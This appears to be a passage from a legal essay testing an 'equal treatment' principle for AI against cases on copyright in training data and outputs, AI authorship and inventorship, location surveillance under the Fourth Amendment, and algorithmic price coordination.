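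Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. He reasoned that nobody could charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce too many competing works. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and he said the case would have been different if they had. He also excused the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for the printed books and merely replaced them with digital copies.

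He did not excuse the pirated library. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that he analysed the training separately from the storage of pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

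The ruling on piracy follows the no-exemption rule. The crime writer could not defend a hard drive full of pirated novels by saying that she meant to learn from them. Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren answers the complaint that Claude will produce competing books, since children who read may grow up to write such books too. But it doesn't answer the complaint about copying, because a school gives children books it has bought, not copies it has made without permission.

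Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He argued that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

The two judges also treated piracy differently. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that Chhabria did not consider the unlawful source decisive. His approach need not favour AI. If a comedian works from a pirated recording, the parody might still be fair use, although the comedian should have paid for the recording. But a developer that keeps pirated books for years as a general library looks more like someone who collects pirated books than the comedian.

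### Whether too many competing books count as harm

Chhabria's objection to the schoolchildren comparison rests on a theory of "market dilution". A model trained on crime novels could write thousands of new ones that copy nobody's plot or wording. Each would be lawful, but together they could leave human authors with fewer readers. Chhabria thought this might do little harm to famous writers but could prevent unknown ones from getting noticed. The authors suing Meta lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Chhabria made clear that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general.

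The Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in its report. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice called the theory "deeply flawed" in a filing of September 1, 2026. The department argued that a court judging training should consider the model's output separately, and that a new book does not cause the relevant kind of harm merely by belonging to the same genre as an old one. Sag agrees, because copyright protects authors' expression and does not protect them from competition as such. He also stresses that Chhabria's discussion was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind other courts.

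Training a model is more like photocopying novels without permission to train ghostwriters than like buying the novels for them. If a publisher bought a shelf of crime novels for each of a thousand ghostwriters and released everything they wrote, the older authors would have no claim, however many sales they lost, because the ghostwriters copied nothing. Equal treatment seems to support the department only if training is compared with this case. If the publisher photocopied the novels without permission instead, it would need a defence for the photocopies, and a court might then ask what effect the whole scheme had on the market. The equal-treatment principle requires the same answer for photocopies and for training data, but it does not determine what that answer is.

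Another possible harm is the loss of licence fees. The Copyright Alliance argues that robust markets for training licences now exist, citing OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. One problem is that counting them is circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge it.

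Yet the court in *Texaco* counted lost licence fees when scientists photocopied articles, because there was already a practical way to buy licences. On that reasoning, a newspaper that regularly sells its archive to AI companies has a better case than someone who once posted on a forum. Sag points out that the well-known licensing deals cover only a tiny fraction of the text that the most advanced models need, and he doubts that licensing could ever cover the billions of works they use. That is a good argument against requiring a licence for everything, but it does little to show that the newspaper shouldn't be paid.

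### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. Its rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to opinions. Headnotes briefly explain the legal points and link to the passages they summarise.

ROSS hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, which the writers graded by how well they answered it. The opinions are free for anyone to use, but the writers based many of their questions on Westlaw's headnotes. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable juror could deny it. He had earlier refused to decide fair use without a trial, as the law firm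 FKKS recounts, but changed his mind in February 2025.

The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough to be protected, and ROSS had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law.

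ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, but the court considered training only an intermediate step towards a competing product, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) covers the remaining factors. The second slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The third went against ROSS, even though it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, because it could have written its questions from the free opinions. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The fourth also went against ROSS, which had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's customers.

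This ruling illustrates the equal-treatment principle. Suppose ROSS had trained human researchers from a handbook that reproduced 2,243 headnotes without permission. The handbook would have infringed copyright even if no client ever opened it. In the actual case, people also did the copying, by writing the memos before any software learned from them, so the court did not need a theory of how machines learn. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when there are very few ways to express an idea, but that objection would apply equally to the handbook.

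The ruling fits less well with the theory of non-expressive use. ROSS's system wrote nothing of its own, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* describes fair use as a strong defence for systems of that type. ROSS lost because its product competed with the source of its training data, even though the product's answers came from public court opinions and infringed nobody's copyright. This weakens the Justice Department's claim that courts should ignore lawful output when they judge training, although a model that can do thousands of tasks is not a substitute for one database.

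Lawyers disagree about how much the decision means for chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasised that ROSS's system was not generative, but that lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, takes the view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The worry is justified for a developer that trains on a newspaper's articles to sell news summaries, but much less so for one whose model learned grammar from the same articles and now edits emails.

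### The government's view and the OpenAI cases

In March 2026 the White House said that it believed training on copyrighted works was lawful, but that the courts should decide. By September the Justice Department had filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft on that question, in a group of cases brought by the *New York Times*, other publishers and book authors before Judge Sidney Stein in New York.

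The department argued that training is highly transformative because a model learns statistical patterns from a text instead of offering the text to readers. It added that the United States needs AI for national security, and that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay for licences. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office, and that the department called enforcing licences cumbersome but took no position on whether a licensing system is feasible. Judge Stein does not have to follow the department's view.

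The argument about patterns is compatible with equal treatment, since it would also excuse a linguist who scanned novels to count how often authors use the passive. The argument about national importance would give AI companies special treatment by excusing their copying because their products are valuable. The crime writer cannot excuse her photocopies because her book will be valuable. Small companies may also be unable to afford computer chips, but that does not entitle them to take chips for free. If Congress thinks AI is important enough to justify an exemption, it can pass one openly.

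OpenAI and Microsoft have asked Stein to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance argues in a brief against them that *Warhol* undermines many of the older fair-use decisions they rely on, and that knowingly using pirated works should weigh heavily against fair use. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled the question by early November 2026. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers filed another suit in October, against Anthropic, alleging among other things that it had bypassed technical protections.

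### When the model repeats a lyric

If the crime writer memorizes a copyrighted song and prints the lyrics in her novel without permission, it is no defense that she learned them lawfully. The law should not treat a model's output more leniently. Even the Justice Department accepts that its argument for training may not cover what the model produces. It is harder to decide whether the user or the provider makes the copy.

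GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked for. In November 2025 the court rejected both arguments. It held that the models contained the lyrics, because anyone could retrieve them, and that this was a form of copying. The German exception for text and data mining did not cover this copying, because it allows copies made for analysis but not a lasting copy inside the model. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, while the users had only asked simple questions. The ruling was open to appeal.

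A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about an image model, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images sued its developer, Stability AI, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the model did not store the photographs or reproduce them in its parameters. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, based on generated images that contained its watermarks. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal the infringing copy ruling.

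Both courts could be right about the facts before them, because a model may retain a famous lyric almost word for word and keep nothing recognisable of an ordinary photograph. Where a simple request retrieves a work, the Munich court's approach makes more sense. A singer's memory of a song is not a copy in law, but a developer can duplicate a model, unlike a memory, and ship it to a million customers, just as a record company can with a disc.

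A court could decide who makes the copy in the output by comparing the provider with the owner of a photocopier or with a pianist in a bar. Someone who uses a photocopier usually brings the book, chooses the page and presses the button, so the machine's owner has a good case that the customer made the copy. A pianist who plays a requested song performs it, even though a customer chose it. ChatGPT's provider resembles the pianist when a user asks for the words of a song, since the user supplies only the title, but resembles the photocopier's owner when the user pastes in the whole lyric and asks for it again in capital letters.

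US courts may give more weight to the user's request. In *Cablevision*, the case about hosted video recorders, the company supplied the television channels, but the court held that the customers made the copies. OpenAI could argue that a user who names a song has likewise chosen exactly what to copy. That argument would fail if the user had asked for a new song about heartbreak and received an old one, because the user would not have known there was anything to copy. If the provider escaped liability as well, the songwriter would have nobody to sue for a copy that would have been unlawful if a human lyricist had supplied it.

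In 2025, a Hungarian court referred similar questions to the EU Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian publisher had complained that Google's chatbot summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether training involves copying, whether the exception for text and data mining would cover it, and whether the provider is responsible when a user's request leads the chatbot to display part of a publication. The Court of Justice's answer would bind national courts throughout the EU, so it could override the Munich court's reasoning.

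### Which side equal treatment favours

AI companies tend to use one comparison for training and another for output. They compare training to a person reading. But CCIA also compares generative models to cameras and word processors, which help a human author but create nothing by themselves. On that view, the user is probably responsible for any infringing output. But a camera doesn't read, and a company that puts other people's books into a machine can't claim a reader's freedom for it. Copyright owners also switch comparisons when they treat training as mere photocopying and then object that the model will compete with them as an author.

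The equal-treatment principle is a comparison between people who use AI and people who don't, so what the developer did matters more than how closely the model resembles a reader. Authors have a stronger case than developers where a developer used pirated books or its model writes out a protected lyric, because a person who did either without AI would infringe copyright. They have a weaker case for a rule that nobody may learn from a work without a licence, because people are already free to do so.

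Training on books that the developer has bought falls between these cases. The best human comparison is probably a company that buys ten thousand crime novels, scans them, and has its staff look for patterns so that it can sell a manual on writing crime novels. The scans are copies, so the company needs a legal defence for making them. US courts would probably accept fair use if the manual taught readers about plot and pacing, but not if people could read it in place of the novels. Congress would break the no-exemption rule if it declared all training lawful while leaving that company liable for its scans, and it would break the no-added-burden rule if it required licences for training but not for the manual.

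## Authorship and invention: rights that require a human contribution

Suppose a painter spends a month on a picture of an opera house in space, and somebody else generates an identical picture with an image model. US copyright law lets the painter stop others from selling copies but gives the person who used the model no such right, so anyone may copy the generated picture.

Copyright and patent law protect only what a person made. Owning a copyright is a legal status, so these laws seem to conflict with the equal-treatment principle as a whole. They don't break the no-exemption rule, since nobody has committed a wrong, or the no-added-burden rule, since the person who used the model has only failed to gain a right.

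### Human authorship in copyright

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. He named the system as the sole author and himself only as the claimant, according to *Thaler Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

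The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. These provisions make no sense for a machine, because it doesn't die or marry. Companies don't die or marry either, and the law can treat a company as the author of what its employees write. But in that case a person still wrote the work.

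On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That leaves the lower court's ruling in place, though Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in another case. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much a person must contribute. Thaler's case could hardly have settled that, because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously.

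### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that people who use AI to assist their creativity keep the copyright in what they create themselves, including their changes to generated material and their arrangement of it. It also concludes that prompts alone do not make someone an author, because they gave users too little control over the output of the models then generally available. The office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. It registered the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the individual images, which came from the image model Midjourney.

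Jason Allen is challenging the office's approach in court. In 2022 he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, and each time it returned four images. He accepted one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The result, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won a state art competition. The office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim, but he refused.

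The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector is not the author, however long this takes. Older cases that did not involve AI support the comparison. One court held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of it, and another held the same of a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. But a man who directed a printing firm in detail as it combined his maps could be an author, because the printers only carried out his instructions.

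Allen prefers the comparison with a photographer. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer could own the copyright in a studio portrait because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The Copyright Office agrees that using a machine does not rule out authorship, but argues that Allen made no comparable decisions. It points to how unreliably Midjourney followed instructions at the time. A request for a white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. According to Midjourney's guide, a prompt for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image that included a cake.

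The office has the better comparison for what Allen did, but it probably expects more of him than the law expects of most photographers. A tourist who photographs a cathedral with a phone usually gets a copyright, even though the phone sets the focus and exposure. The office replies that this copyright covers only the tourist's own choices, such as the angle, and not the cathedral. Allen also made choices, but they were between finished images, and he has conceded that picking out one shell on a beach may not make somebody its owner.

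Better tools could change the result without any change in the law. The office's brief does not cover models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to lengthen a shadow and turn the singer's head, and gets exactly those changes, has a claim much more like that of the man with the maps.

The office's demand that Allen exclude the Midjourney image from his copyright claim does not break the no-added-burden rule, because a publisher who adds an introduction to an old novel must also exclude the novel. But the demand is hard to enforce. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the office found out only because the picture had been in the national news, so an applicant with a less famous picture could leave out the use of AI and go unnoticed.

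Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* reports that in August 2025 Allen asked the federal court in Colorado to rule for him without a trial. In January 2026 the government asked the court to rule in its favor, also without a trial. The case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

Even if the office is right to compare Allen to the collector, he is worse off than the collector. A human painter would own the copyright in the commissioned painting and could sell it to the collector, but Allen cannot buy the copyright in the Midjourney image because nobody owns it.

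### Computer-generated works in the UK and India

The UK's copyright statute of 1988 fills this gap. If a computer generates a work that has no human author, the law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as its author. Protection lasts for fifty years after the work is made, rather than seventy years after the author's death. In one respect this treats people who use computers better than people who don't, because someone who arranges for a human artist to paint a picture does not become its author. The statute also requires the work to be "original", and it is unclear how a work without a human author can meet that requirement.

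The UK government now wants to end this protection, as it set out in March in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the government would prefer to remove copyright from wholly computer-generated works and keep it for works that people create with AI's help. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* notes that no immediate change will follow. Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, complained in October that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright* (2026)).

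India has a similar provision, under which the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". In August 2026 its Copyright Office considered the picture that Thaler had tried to register in the United States. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports that Thaler again named his AI system as the author, this time under the name DABUS. The registrar rejected the application but found that Thaler himself had caused the picture to be created, because he had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs. Thaler could apparently have had the copyright if he had agreed to name himself as the author.

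### Who invented the molecule

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. Unlike a copyright holder, a patent holder can enforce this right against someone who came up with the same invention independently.

Thaler also applied for US patents that named DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023.

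The person must also have conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, so that only ordinary skill is needed to make it work. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies this test whether or not the inventor used AI. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and notes that inventors have always been free to use "the services, ideas, and aid of others".

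This guidance replaced a February 2024 version, which applied a test for joint inventors to people who worked with AI. The test asks whether each inventor contributed significantly. The office now says this test makes no sense for one person working with AI, because AI is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration rather than new law, and say the office is encouraging examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

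Suppose a chemist is looking for a molecule that blocks an enzyme. If she works out the structure by hand and knows how to make it, she has conceived it and may patent it, provided it is new, useful and not obvious.

Now suppose she uses a search tool, which finds papers on two hundred related molecules. She notices that the same part of each molecule binds to the enzyme, and she designs a new molecule around that part. She is still the inventor, because she formed the idea and the tool only gave her information. A library or a colleague could have given her the same papers.

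Finally, suppose an AI system goes through the laboratory's data overnight without being asked about the enzyme. The chemist finds a report with the structure of a new molecule, a way to make it and an explanation of why it should work. She follows the instructions, and the molecule works. Under the ordinary test she did not conceive the molecule, so she cannot patent it. The AI's developer cannot patent it either, because nobody there had thought of it. The result would probably be the same if she had asked the system for "something that blocks this enzyme", because she would have supplied only a goal.

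Patent law does not make someone an inventor for reading a colleague's notebook, so she is not an inventor merely because she formed the idea in her own mind when she read and understood the report. She may still patent what she adds. If the proposed molecule turns out to be toxic and she works out how to change it, she is the inventor of the changed version.

In practice she might get a patent on the original molecule anyway. The patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and nothing in the chemical structure would show that they weren't. But the patent would be vulnerable if a competitor later sued and obtained the laboratory's records.

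### Whether refusing protection penalises AI

Abbott objects to this result, but he also represents Thaler in the dispute. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* (2024), a page that follows Allen's case, reports that Allen hired Thaler's lawyer in April 2025.

Abbott's argument about patents resembles his argument about taxes on chatbots and employees. If a drug company can patent what its chemists invent but not what its AI invents, it has a reason to keep using chemists even when the AI would find better drugs for less money. It also has a reason to lie about who had the idea. Abbott would let applicants name the AI as the inventor and give the patent to the AI's owner, so that no person would take credit for work they had not done.

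The usual reply is that patents and copyrights exist to reward or encourage people, and a machine needs no encouragement. The UK government takes this view of copyright, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*. It holds that copyright should protect human creativity, and that there is minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection for computer-generated works or that it affects innovation. The lack of use is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of the time since 1988 computers could generate very little that anyone wanted to copy.

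Abbott answers that the encouragement is for the people who build, buy and run the machines. This argument is strong for medicines. Finding a molecule may cost little, but testing it on patients can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company may not pay for the tests if a rival can then sell the same drug. Some of this incentive exists without a patent, because US and EU law stop rivals from relying on a new drug's trial data for several years, whoever invented it. The argument is much weaker for pictures, because someone who can generate an image in ten seconds needs little encouragement, and a copyright would restrict everyone else for decades.

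People also dispute whether refusing protection treats anyone unequally. The chemist is not treated unequally, because if a human colleague had handed her the same report, the colleague would have been the inventor instead of her. Patent law already denies protection to people who merely find something useful. A grower who finds an unusual wild tree and takes cuttings from it cannot patent it, because US plant patents require the inventor to have contributed to the plant's creation.

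Her employer has a better complaint. A company that pays a chemist to invent a molecule normally owns the patent, because employment contracts transfer it, but the company gets no patent if it pays for an AI that invents the same molecule. Applied to the company with and without AI, the equal-treatment principle supports Abbott, at least on patents. His remedy is to name the machine as the inventor, but a legislature could also remove the reason to lie by following the UK and Indian approach to copyright and giving the patent to whoever set the AI to work.

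### When AI makes inventions obvious

An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, an imaginary competent worker who knows the published research and uses the usual tools. Abbott argues that once inventors routinely use AI, courts should assume that the skilled person uses it too. A molecule that would have taken years and much insight to find in 1990 may be obvious if any chemist with a standard AI model could find it in an afternoon.

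This makes Abbott's proposal less generous to AI users than it first seems. They could patent what their machines invent, but only if other people's machines would not readily find it. As the machines improved, fewer inventions would qualify. Abbott thinks almost everything might eventually be obvious, and patents would then do little to encourage research.

Courts would find this test hard to apply. They could give a standard model the same problem, but a model trained after the invention became public might reproduce the answer from its training data. They would need a model from before the application date, and would have to decide how many attempts to allow it and how much help to include in the prompt.

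The standard would also apply to people who don't use AI. The chemist who worked out her molecule by hand would lose her patent if an ordinary colleague using an AI model could easily have found it. Abbott would accept that result, as he would accept holding human drivers to the standard of a safer machine. The result is also consistent with equal treatment, because patent law has never given inventors extra credit for working without a tool such as a microscope.

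## Acts the law tolerated because they were slow or costly

The most serious objection to the no-added-burden rule is that the law tolerates many small harms only because they are rare. Once AI makes such a harm common, it may be worth prohibiting. The rule depends on the assumption that if the law lets people do something by hand, it can let them do it as often as they like.

Suppose people who clean gutters write to strangers to offer their services, and reading each message wastes 10 cents' worth of somebody's time. If they write 1,000 messages a year by hand, they do $100 of harm, and a law against it that cost $50,000 a year to enforce would not be worth the money. If language models let them send 10 million a year, they do $1 million of harm. A law that stopped all the messages would save $950,000 a year after the cost of enforcement, although no single message is worse than before.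 The law starts to pay for itself at 500,000 messages a year.

These figures show a weakness in Easterbrook's view that cheaper copying did not call for a change in the substance of the law. Each message here is lawful, so there is no prohibition to enforce, whereas in mass fraud the law already prohibits every attempt and only has to deter it.

Harm does not always rise in proportion to the number of acts. Most people would delete their fiftieth message about gutters unread, so it would do less harm than the first. With the searchable file on a million strangers, harm probably rises faster than the number of facts collected. A stalker learns little from a note that a woman goes to a certain gym, but he can learn where to find her alone from a file that also lists her workplace, doctor and usual way home.

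### Police surveillance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. Following a suspect's car along a public road is not a search, because anyone could watch it go by. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to officers who had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the signal. The officers learned nothing about the car's journey from the beeper that they could not have learned by watching the road. The court thus treated tracking by beeper the same as tracking by eye. It left open how it would treat round-the-clock surveillance.

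In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a satellite tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority relied on the narrow ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car. But Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of officers, so police would seldom have tried it.

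The appeals court had already ruled for Jones under the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations can together amount to a search even if none is a search by itself. One neighbour may see a man go into a clinic and another may see him leave a church, but nobody sees everything he does for a month. The theory is a legal version of the objection about scale, for cases where harm rises faster than the number of observations.

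The law professor Orin Kerr objected in a 2012 article that courts would struggle to apply the theory, because they would have to decide how many days of tracking are too many and whether to add a week of satellite tracking to a week of camera footage. He had earlier defended a different idea, which he called equilibrium-adjustment, that courts tighten the rules when a new technology gives police much more power and loosen them when it helps criminals, to restore roughly the old balance. Cars, for example, let bootleggers drive away before an officer could get a warrant, and in 1925 the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect it contained contraband.

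Equilibrium-adjustment conflicts with equal treatment of acts, because it lets courts change the rules to keep the same protection. Lessig would have made the same choice for children online. Equilibrium-adjustment also gives courts a baseline, which is how much power police had before the new technology, though courts may disagree about how much that was.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) fits Kerr's description. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies. The records included a period before anybody suspected him. The closest human equivalent is a witness with an impossibly good memory, because officers could not have gone back to follow him, however much they spent.

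The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police ran out of leads and obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres. Google first gave them anonymous records for the hour around the robbery, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a six-to-three majority (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*).

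The government argued that a short stretch of location data was too little to count as a search. The court held instead that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" police obtain. Crocker and Lynch (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The ruling avoids the problem Kerr saw in the mosaic theory, that judges would have to count days. But it also means that getting an hour of location data from Google is a search, even though an officer needs no warrant to stand outside a bank for the same hour and write down who passes.

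The court gave two main reasons that bear on this difference. One was that police could pick any hour from a database of everyone's movements, so how much they could have taken mattered even though they took little. The other was that many people use Google's Location History as a personal journal, which makes it like the emails and calendars they keep on Google's servers. The second reason is compatible with equal treatment, since police generally need a warrant to read a paper diary in somebody's desk. The first is compatible only if we compare the database to an officer who has stood on every corner for years.

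Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, points out that the decision stops short of banning police access to location histories. It also leaves open whether police need a warrant to search camera footage with AI. *Carpenter* did not question the use of ordinary security cameras, and a city can have software search the footage of a thousand cameras for one man's face without taking any data from his phone. The nearest appellate ruling concerned planes that photographed most of Baltimore during the day. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that police needed a warrant to use the images because they could trace people's movements from them over several days. On that reasoning, police could also need a warrant to use footage from a network of ordinary cameras once software can join the pictures together.

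All these rulings limit the state. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a private company that compiles a million profiles, so only a legislature, or a court applying another body of law, could restore the old balance for such companies.

### A guy named Bob

The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, but not from charging high prices. In *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, Ohlhausen (2017), then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested applying this law to pricing software by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not do something, an algorithm probably may not do it either. She also accepted the other half of the equal-treatment principle, since she thought using algorithms within existing antitrust rules was unlikely to create new kinds of liability.

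In Ohlhausen's example, a man named Bob collects confidential pricing plans from every company in a market and then tells each of them what to charge. This is unlawful because competitors may not use a go-between to share information they may not share directly. Her test works equally well for sellers who make their own agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed prices with other sellers and wrote code to carry out the agreement. He pleaded guilty and agreed to a $20,000 fine (Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen, *What About Bob?*, 2024).

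The allegations against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, closely match the story of Bob and the confidential plans. Prosecutors said the software used sensitive data from competing landlords and enabled them to compete less, according to ProPublica. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and a judge in North Carolina later approved the settlement (WSOC-TV). RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data to determine rents and may not train its models on data from active leases (MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026)). According to the Department of Justice, RealPage also may not telephone or email landlords to gather such data for its recommendations, so the judgment covers data collected by a person like Bob as well as by software.

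The test does not settle how much advice Bob may give. In a private lawsuit against RealPage, the court refused to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because landlords had departed from the recommended rents as much as 10% to 20% of the time. A court in Nevada dismissed a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels because nothing required them to follow the software. The federal agencies argued that competitors who agree on a starting price break the law even if they later deviate from it. Ohlhausen and her co-authors, whose law firm represents a defendant in the RealPage litigation, prefer the courts' approach. The same question would arise if a consultant with a notebook had recommended the rents, so the Bob test has succeeded here in turning a question about software into an old one about agreements.

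### Programs that learn to charge more

Ohlhausen also gave the example of a desert town in 1970 with three petrol stations around its only stoplight and no others for 150 miles. At six one Monday morning, one owner climbs a ladder and raises his price by five cents a gallon, then lowers it again at ten. He does this every Monday. If the other owners eventually follow and all three keep the higher price, they have not violated antitrust law, because they never made an agreement.

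She gave two reasons for tolerating this. The first is that there is no sensible remedy, since a court can hardly order an owner to ignore the sign across the road, and trying to would end in government control of prices. The second is that the arrangement tends to collapse by itself if the sellers have different costs or products, or can give secret discounts.

Under the Bob test, a program may raise its price and wait for others to follow if a person may. But the second reason for tolerating this depends on how often it succeeds. If programs succeed much more often than people do, the law may be tolerating a practice that it left legal because success was too rare to make a ban worthwhile. Conversable Economist (2017), a blog that was otherwise favorable to the test, raised this concern when Ohlhausen proposed the test.

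*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a score for how well each works in each situation. In the main experiment, two simulated companies sold similar products. Every period, each company's program chose one of fifteen prices after seeing the previous period's prices. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions.

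The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level, as a share of the rise a monopoly could achieve. If competing companies would earn $100 each and a monopoly would earn $200 on each product, a gain of 85% means each company earns $185. The average gain was 85% with two companies, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a price cut, earned only a little more than the competitive profit.

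These results count against Ohlhausen's second reason. The products differed somewhat, which she expected to make coordination harder, and the gain was 71% even when one company's costs were only a quarter of the other's. People did much worse in the early laboratory research that Calvano and colleagues cite, where human sellers almost never coordinated without an agreement once there were four or more of them, though some later experiments found that people do better than that.

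The programs learned very slowly, however, and with typical settings needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, and a real shop's products or competitors would probably have changed by then. But the programs began to raise profits long before they finished learning.

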